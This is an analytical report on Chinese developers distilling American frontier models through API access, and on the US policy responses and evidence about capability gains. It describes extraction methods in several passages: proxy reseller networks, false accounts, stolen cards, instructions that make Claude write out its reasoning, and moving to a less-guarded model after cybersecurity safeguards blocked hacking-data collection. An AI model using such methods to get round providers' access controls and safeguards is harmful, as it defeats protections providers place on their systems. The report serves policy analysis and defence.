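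These methods weaken a detector that looks for repetitive prompts, because a relayed request comes from a real programmer with a bug to fix. They also harm the followers' own customers. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the relayed traffic, along with live credentials for a Russian government database. An engineer who had chosen a Chinese model to keep data in China could not have known that the data was going to an American company.

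Anthropic says SenseTime obtained Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, by buying transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax reportedly set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the reseller to collect conversations, which seems likely, though resale alone could also have been profitable.

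An intermediary can sell the same transcript to several developers, and the original provider may never learn who bought it.

### Reports from OpenAI, Google and the US government

Other companies have made complaints like Anthropic's. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. OpenAI later made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and Google published its own threat report on distillation early in 2026. Because several companies describe the same practice, it is less likely that Anthropic misread its own traffic.

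On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also listed the models and skills that several of the companies had targeted. For example, they said StepFun had used Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding ability.

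The advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's reports. According to SecureWorld, it cites industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, and it repeats that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had published both findings in February. The agencies' lists of GPT, Gemini and Grok models must come from other sources, which the agencies do not name. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

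The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of Anthropic's September report, says that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. It describes an attempt by Z.ai to distill Fable and says that Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus. The agencies may have seen traffic on a cloud platform that Anthropic could not inspect, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

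### Which DeepSeek models the advisory can mean

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Those dates cannot be right for every model on the list, which includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek had also released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

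| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed American models available by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 and R1, original versions | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and possibly a small GPT-4 variant |
| R1, updated version | May 2025 | Also Claude 3.7, the Gemini 2.5 previews and, for six days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Also Grok 4 and, for about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
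| V3.2 | December 2025 | All of them |

The agencies probably used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models and gave an end date that was too early. They seem to have been similarly imprecise about MiniMax. They said it used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. A later version, such as M2.1, would fit the timeline.

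The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, which could have used any of the listed models for V3.2. But the advisory can't support the popular claim that the original R1, released in January 2025, owed its success to Claude. It also omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious American model to copy for long chains of reasoning at that time. The listed models that could have been used for the original R1 are mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a reasoning model.

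Moonshot's list contains a different kind of error because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under an open license. Moonshot could download that model and generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers, so its use of the model is not evidence of whether API restrictions work.

### What Chinese researchers wrote themselves

Chinese documents provide evidence independent of American companies' accounts of their own logs. The November Reuters investigation, relayed by AsiaOne, found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models.

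An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Organizations working for China's military should be among the least able to buy access to American models. The researchers still obtained the output, though they may have used datasets that others had collected.

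Researchers have little reason to falsely report using an American model in a technical paper, so such reports are good evidence that distillation is widespread. They are much weaker evidence about the large campaigns, because the Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers worked at a tiny fraction of the scale that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Companies are also less likely than academics to publish how they obtained their training data, especially if they used false accounts.

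### How reliable the counts are

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has a political interest in the outcome. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check its counts.

Still, Anthropic's accusations are specific enough to be embarrassing if they are false. In February it said that the technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched MiniMax's product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic is therefore probably right about who was behind most of the large campaigns, but it is much less certain how many of the exchanges were used for training.

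The totals could be too low because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. A careful distiller may go undetected if it splits its work among several cloud companies or buys transcripts from a reseller, since the traffic that produced those transcripts looks like the original user's.

They could also overstate the amount of training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of Claude's answers to serve their customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion". Some requests also failed. When one developer sent over 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, Claude rejected the vast majority, although the developer then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Anthropic may also have attributed some exchanges to the wrong company, since Alibaba's accounts carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

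Intent is easier to infer for some requests than for others. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then converted the results into a format for fine-tuning. These steps have no obvious innocent explanation. But Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their training systems, much as other programmers do. This broke Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers and probably helped Alibaba, but it is not distillation. Anthropic doesn't say whether its count of 151 million includes such work.

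The agencies believe that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development because the campaigns are large and sophisticated, but neither fact shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from the outputs of American models.

### How the accused companies and Beijing answered

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A lawyer would probably advise an accused company to say nothing, so their silence isn't an admission, but it leaves Anthropic's specific claims about accounts and dates unanswered.

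The Chinese government has been more vocal. In April, after a White House memo accused Chinese organizations of industrial-scale distillation, the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the claims to suppress Chinese companies. It also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models.

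These two replies are in tension. If distillation is a normal practice that everyone uses, Chinese companies quite plausibly distilled Claude. The ministry's defense is mainly that the companies did nothing wrong, and it doesn't address the false identities or the stolen payment cards. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and DeepSeek expressly allows others to distill R1, so an American startup can do so without fake accounts.

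The state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The objection has some merit. The advisory makes detailed accusations but includes little that a reader could use to verify them, and its confused dates make it less credible.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want American companies to detect distillation better, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. For detection, they suggest looking for accounts whose usage is too high for their subscription, or that reach their maximum usage immediately. The second signal could work well against transfer stations, because the owner of an account that is likely to last only a week or so has good reason to use it heavily from the first day. A reseller can leave new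 accounts idle at first so they look more natural, but it then has to pay for more of them.

The agencies' examples of altered answers are fairly mild. SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get a worse answer, but not necessarily a wrong one. Jiang's test of heavy rewording suggested that mild changes may not hinder a distiller much either. The agencies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, which requires a provider to know who they are.

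Sharing information would help against campaigns split among several providers, and Anthropic already shares some technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. But SecureWorld points out that the agencies didn't say who should organize wider sharing or how the law would protect companies that take part.

### Detection, delay and prevention

Anthropic has become fairly good at finding large campaigns, but usually only after they have collected a great deal of data. In its best published case, it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already made over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not say that the discovery delayed the release. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day, so MiniMax evidently still found Claude's answers useful.

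There is even less evidence about how long bans delay distillers. Anthropic says Alibaba changed pools "quickly" after the ban, but not how long that took or how far its traffic fell in the meantime. Daily traffic counts from before and after a ban would show how much time a distiller loses, and Anthropic could publish them without revealing how its detectors work.

The summer's traffic is also not a full test of the newest controls. Anthropic can now require suspicious accounts to verify their identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common method for exposing Claude's reasoning. These changes may partly explain why Chinese developers have reportedly found American models harder to distill this autumn.

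Prevention seems to have worked where Anthropic kept a model or a skill from the general public. Anthropic has observed no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is on general sale. This is stronger evidence than it would be for a widely sold model, where attempts might go undetected, because a sudden increase in requests is easier to notice when a model has a short list of known users.

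Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers to hacking challenges from Fable 5, which was generally available but had strong safeguards against cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic, the safeguards hampered the attempt until Z.ai gave up. Z.ai employees then turned to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade that model's answers.

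## What governments add to private restrictions

When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Z.ai in the summer of 2026, Z.ai's employees moved to another American company's model. Anthropic can close accounts on its own service, but it can't make its competitors do the same, and it can't fine a firm in Beijing or freeze the firm's money abroad. A government can, in principle, do these things. By early December 2026 the US government had made accusations, issued advice and tightened chip controls, but it is not publicly known to have punished any company for distillation.

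| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about API answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | In force since April 23 | Promises help to US companies and imposes no penalty |
| Entity List | In force, with no known listing over distillation | Restricts exports to listed companies, but probably not API answers |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force since November 19 | Limits computing power, not answers |
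| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, not law | Would name distillers and authorize sanctions |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law | Might let the government license API access |
| Emergency-powers order | Proposed by a think tank | Would bar US companies from serving named developers |
| Guidance on sharing warnings | Requested from two agencies | Would help companies detect campaigns together |

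### What is already in force

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the administration to tell US companies who is distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The day after the signing, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The joint advisory of September 2026 is the most visible result so far. None of this makes distillation harder for a Chinese developer unless a US company uses the information it receives to block it.

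The penalty politicians mention most is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations. Suppliers need a license to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. But CNAS points out that the department does not currently count cloud computing or a model's answers as controlled items. If it listed the coding follower in Hangzhou, an American chip dealer would need a license to sell to it, but an American AI company could probably still answer its bug reports. The listing would oblige US companies to screen their customers more carefully, and many would no doubt refuse a listed company to protect their reputations.

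The rule that took effect on November 19 controls chips as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. That makes it harder for a follower to rent the machines it would use to train on its 300,000 solutions. It probably doesn't affect how the follower gets the solutions, since a US company that answers requests from a data center in Virginia isn't exporting chips.

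The same rule formally removed the only export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The category covered only the weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from buying a model's outputs. Still, its removal leaves no standing export control written specifically for AI models. The government can evidently intervene in other ways, as it did with its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But that order shut out allies along with any distillers, so it is a poor template for a permanent rule.

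### The bills before Congress

As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026) would legally define unauthorized distillation as a "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also do at least one of three things: get around access controls, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and how well the timing matches another model's development.

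The bill would give agencies 180 days from enactment to complete a first assessment of which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or supplied the accounts, and another 30 to report to Congress. They would also publish a list of attackers. A Commerce-led committee would then vote on adding those companies to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their property. Attackers running a large campaign can collect what they need within hours, so any effect would have to come from fear of later punishment.

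The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283 on April 22. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and add work for about five full-time employees. The office expected the bill to expose very few additional people or companies to penalties. Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, but the Senate was stalled on its own version, according to MeriTalk. H.R. 8283 was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

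The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap in the Entity List. Export law was written for things that cross borders, and this bill would extend it to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. BillTrack50 summarizes the test as access from outside the item's physical location that poses a serious risk to national security. CNAS believes this would give the Commerce Department power over APIs as well as rented chips. That seems plausible, because every API request runs on controlled chips. But a customer who asks Claude to fix a bug doesn't control the chip the way a customer renting it does. The department could avoid this problem by controlling access to the model itself, but it recently deleted the export-control category it would need to do that.

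The House passed this bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup, a bill tracker, still listed it there in August. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. A narrower third bill would have the government's standards agency write advice for companies on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

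### An emergency order with two levels of sanction

CNAS wants the president to act without waiting for Congress by issuing an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The proposed order includes a lighter and a heavier sanction.

The lighter sanction would forbid US cloud and AI companies from serving a named developer. If the government named Alibaba and its subsidiaries, OpenAI could no longer legally sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba could still use American banks and sell to American shops. The heavier sanction would freeze the developer's US property and bar Americans from nearly all business with it. It would automatically extend to any company in which the developer owns 50 percent or more. CNAS would start with the heavier sanction for transfer stations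 and the lighter one for Chinese developers, then impose the heavier one on the developers if they kept distilling.

A customer that Anthropic refuses can now go to OpenAI or Google, and no provider can prevent this alone. A legal ban on service would apply to every American provider, so none would lose the sale to an American competitor.

CNAS is not quite consistent about the order's reach. It argues that the order would overcome the limits of the Entity List, but later writes that without the Remote Access Security Act, even sanctions under emergency powers could not fully stop US companies from processing a developer's API requests. The emergency-powers law also exempts information and "informational materials". Federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and someone challenging the order could argue that a model's answers are information too.

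### Why companies hesitate to warn one another

Suppose Anthropic finds sixty suspicious accounts that share five payment cards. OpenAI would want the card details, because the same transfer station may be using those cards for OpenAI accounts. Anthropic's lawyers have two reasons to hesitate to share them. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to discuss their customers. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether the exception covers regular warnings to a whole industry.

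The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has begun to help its members share information about distillation. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that this sharing remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. CNAS notes that xAI is not a member, and it wants the forum to admit routing services such as OpenRouter solely for this information sharing, since they know which customer sent a request.

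CNAS and the Law Reform Institute want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue joint guidance on information sharing. The two agencies issued similar guidance for cyberattacks in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing of technical warnings should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote an exemption into law the next year. But distillers typically use ordinary paid accounts, not malware, so their activity doesn't fit neatly into that framework. CNAS also wants the new guidance to confirm that existing exceptions to the privacy law allow companies to share account details, network addresses, patterns of behavior and hashes (coded fingerprints) of prompts.

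Guidance of this kind would mainly save time. According to Just Security, narrow sharing would probably survive an antitrust challenge today, but a lawyer would have to examine each case first. With guidance, Anthropic's security staff could send the card details the same day. That would be too late to stop the fastest collections, but it could shorten a campaign that runs for weeks, as Alibaba's did.

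The hashes are the weakest part of the plan. An ordinary hash changes completely if one character of the prompt changes, so a distiller could defeat it by adding a random word. A fuzzier fingerprint would match similar prompts, but it would also reveal more about what the customer wrote, and a court might then treat it as content that the privacy law protects. A software company that one provider flags by mistake can now move to another, but if providers shared warnings and trusted each other's flags, it might lose access to all of them at once.

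### Whether sanctions would deter distillation

The case for sanctions starts from the well-supported claim that private defenses cost distillers very little. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large Chinese transfer station, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Just Security concludes that only a government can impose consequences severe enough to change the developers' behavior.

Sanctions would deter a developer from distilling if stopping reduced their expected cost by more than distillation is worth to it. That reduction equals the cost of sanctions multiplied by the drop in the chance of being sanctioned. With invented numbers, suppose that distillation is worth $100 million, sanctions would cost $2 billion, and the chance of sanctions is 30 percent if the developer continues and 10 percent if it stops. Stopping would reduce the expected cost of sanctions by $400 million,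 so the developer would be better off stopping. If it thinks the chance would still be 28 percent after stopping, the reduction is only $40 million, and it would be better off continuing.

The chance that a distiller will be sanctioned, p, currently looks low. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Next Web noted that the White House had issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) appeared on July 21, but three months later *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not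 put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A president can bargain with a threat he hasn't carried out, which is why Just Security defends this kind of discretion, but a threat also loses force when it stays unused through repeated disclosures.

Supporters of sanctions pay less attention to q, the risk that remains after a developer stops. The November chip rule applies to companies headquartered in China whether or not they distill. The panel's list also included the memory-chip maker CXMT, so distillation can't have been the only reason for the list. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that Washington will restrict it for being Chinese and successful. To change that conclusion, the government would have to offer something in return for stopping, such as a promise not to list the company. Just Security suggests that developers could give "verifiable commitments",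 but verifying that a company has not trained on Claude's answers would probably mean inspecting its training data, which neither the company nor Beijing is likely to allow.

The potential loss, L, also varies widely between firms. Full blocking would hurt Alibaba badly because of its business abroad, but it would also hurt American investors and merchants, which makes the threat less believable. Yet Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted in its September report. Moonshot is easier to sanction without hurting Americans, but it has less to lose.

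### Objections to sanctions

A sanctioned transfer station can close and reopen under another name. The 50 percent rule covers a new company that a sanctioned one owns, but not one that a former manager's relative sets up with the same software. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department tell US providers to examine more closely any newcomer that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a sanctioned station. This would probably raise the stations' costs, but providers already look for such links, and the stations already try to hide them. Sanctions on a few developers also leave others free to learn from the models those developers have published.

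Proof is a more serious difficulty, because a mistaken sanction does far more harm than a mistaken account ban. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the September advisory contained dates that can't be right. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that H.R. 8283 could put companies on a public list based on claims by American AI companies, without independently verified evidence. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Just Security expects the required assessments to produce better evidence, including about how much each developer depends on distillation. Both could be right, and a published summary would make the list more persuasive to other governments.

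The bill could also reach people nobody in Congress seems to have in mind. As introduced, its "entities of concern" include any foreign person, wherever they live, who carries out an extraction attack, and breaking a provider's ban on training counts as an attack. A university group in Paris that trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission would meet that definition. The bill excludes training that follows the provider's terms, but those terms make no exception for universities. A provider could widen the federal definition by editing its own contract, and officials could apply it without a court deciding whether the clause is enforceable. The critics 何 cites would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source work and safety research.

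Government measures would also burden American companies and friendly countries. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would disrupt payments and hosting, and create legal doubts for US firms that have built products on freely downloadable Chinese models. CNAS found transfer-station software concentrated on servers in Hong Kong and Singapore, so Washington needs Singapore's help to shut the stations down. But the November rule imposed new chip licensing requirements on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which may make Singapore's help harder to get.

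China could retaliate as well. State-run China Daily carried a warning in July, in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), and the Ministry of Commerce made a similar threat of countermeasures in September. The threat is credible because Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which many electronics makers need, during the 2025 trade dispute. The administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests it takes this risk seriously.

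Some critics deny that distillation is an offense. They see it as a standard technique that the leading companies use themselves, and they see the sanctions as trade policy. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, accepts that there are real security concerns but calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". H.R. 8283 gives these critics some support because it applies only to foreigners. xAI could distill OpenAI's models without becoming an entity of concern, while a Chinese company that did the same could lose its access to US technology. Supporters can reply that national security law often treats foreign rivals differently, and that xAI does not answer to China's security services. This is a reasonable defense of the bill as a security measure, but making it means giving up the claim that distillation itself is theft.

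Limiting the law to fraud would answer much of this criticism, because using false identities or stolen payment cards is wrong no matter who does it. But such a law would not cover a developer that buys answers under its own name in Singapore and quietly trains on them, and the provider would have only its contract to rely on.

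## How much capability a follower gains from a leader's outputs

The case for restricting access assumes that a rival gains a lot from a leading model's answers. Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but it doesn't estimate either fraction. Some researchers who themselves train models on other models' outputs think the benefit is much smaller than policymakers in Washington believe.

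### What distillation saves in computing

The fullest public estimate of this gain is in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. Several Chinese companies are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer developer can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI finds training on outputs the most promising, because the other two options help rich companies about as much as poor ones.

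The first evidence is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller open models that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers. In the table, AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Current models score far higher, so the table is useful mainly for comparing R1 with the smaller models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
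| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than other models needed, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. The size of the reduction depends on the test. The smallest distilled model reached most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third of it on AIME. The table omits the Qwen models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much each one gained.

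According to a footnote in the essay, the students learned from R1's full probabilities, which an API customer can't see. This is probably a mistake, because Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on data derived from R1, and Epoch AI itself counts the training data as 800,000 written examples. If the students learned from text alone, their results are better evidence of what a follower can do through an API. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas American providers hide their models' complete reasoning.

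The second piece of evidence covers a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. For models of equal size, training computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 needed roughly a sixth as much. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The bound applies only to Olmo 3, and a company with a better teacher might save more. It also excludes the computation used to make the data. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects that the team used millions of hours of processor time, some of it to generate synthetic data. When a follower buys answers through an API, the provider does that computation.

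The third comparison is between OpenAI's full-size models and the "mini" versions distilled from them. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, judging by their speed, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, though, especially tests of factual recall.

From these three cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. A developer with 10 percent of the leader's computing would perform like one with 30 percent if the saving were threefold, and like one with 60 percent if it were sixfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the cases measure different things, since Olmo 3 needed less training data and the mini models needed fewer parameters. Its estimate is still the best available, and it is large enough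 to support the first premise of the case for restrictions, that followers gain substantial capability from the leader's outputs.

### Controlled experiments from 2026

Academic experiments can isolate the effect of a teacher model, but only on small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on the output of three commercial models. It reports the student's scores on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

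| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Part of the large gain on GSM8K probably came from learning the required answer format rather than arithmetic, because a model of this size should solve more than 1 percent of school arithmetic problems without help. On MATH, the teachers' reasoning added only one to five points over final answers alone.

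A November study, *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is closer to what followers now want, which is skill at long tasks with many steps. A student model works on a task and can consult a stronger model whose internals it can't see. Training then compares the student's own attempts with what it learned from those consultations. When tested without the stronger model, a student with four billion parameters gained about five points on both a command-line benchmark and a software-repair benchmark. A student with nine billion parameters gained 9.9 and 4.4 points, respectively.

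Some of that gain comes from reinforcement learning itself, but a version that learned only from its own unaided successes did worse than the full method. A version that only imitated the adviser's responses also did worse, scoring 55.4 on the study's main benchmark compared with 59.8 for the full method. The full method needs the adviser throughout training, so a provider could interrupt it by closing the follower's accounts halfway through, but this would not stop a follower that imitates answers it has already saved.

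Distillation can also make a student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students usually improved, but on some tasks at least one performed worse than before distillation. All these experiments are much smaller than the campaigns. *ReAD* (2026), which studies how training on one skill affects others, uses budgets of 20 to 150 million tokens, about a thousandth of what the first three companies Anthropic accused may have collected.

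### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

The NSA, CISA and FBI make much stronger claims than Epoch. They call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models.

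That last point is weaker than it sounds. R1's whole fine-tuning set had perhaps 6.4 billion tokens. OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens at the time, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, so a set of that size would have cost about $384,000 at full price, or 7 percent of the published figure. DeepSeek would, however, have saved a lot compared with what OpenAI spent developing o1.

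In his February essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that distilled data can bring massive gains in a skill for which the follower has no training pipeline of its own. But he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought the far larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could bring a meaningful improvement.

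Lambert is more doubtful in a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks distillation matters mainly at the start of post-training, where a follower might fine-tune on answers to about a million prompts. The follower still has to generate and filter more data after that and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, fine-tuning has contributed a smaller share of the final result. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Two leading open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts, had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often worked best.

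Lambert builds open models, and the accusation that such models are just copies of Claude threatens his work's reputation. But he has direct experience of the process, which the agencies probably lack. He and the agencies disagree outright about whether data from Claude Fable 5 shaped Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely. Anthropic was running Fable 5 by June 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by July 23, when *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims.

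A few weeks is long enough to collect a dataset and perhaps use it in a late round of fine-tuning, but too short for the data to shape the long process that Lambert describes. Moonshot could therefore have taken the data, as the agencies say, and gained little from it, as Lambert says. K3 could also have gained a good deal from older Claude models, which the agencies list too.

### Whether reinforcement learning can start without a teacher

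Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest argument that followers could do without distillation. He says Chinese companies use distilled data mostly as a "cold start", which gets a model solving some problems so that reinforcement learning has successes to reward. The big improvements come afterward, when the model learns from its own attempts. In his view, a follower that lost access to Claude could get that start in other ways and would be only somewhat worse off.

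His main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. R1-Zero learned to reason well, though its output was hard to read. DeepSeek then used some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up output as cold-start training data for R1. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $1 million and could have taken a little over a week. So even in 2025, a well-equipped developer could cheaply replace a teacher model with reinforcement learning for mathematics and short programming problems.

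R1-Zero is an imperfect test because its base model, V3, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens that probably included some ChatGPT answers from the public internet. The agencies say DeepSeek also distilled American models for V3. Millidge raises the same doubt about a recent Microsoft model that supposedly learned to reason from scratch, since reasoning traces are now common on the web.

The argument also gets weaker as tasks get harder. In earlier work, DeepSeek had its model attempt each problem 64 times. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 64. At 0.1 percent, the chance drops to 6 percent, and most of the problems contribute nothing to reinforcement learning. A few thousand good examples from a teacher could raise the model's success rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

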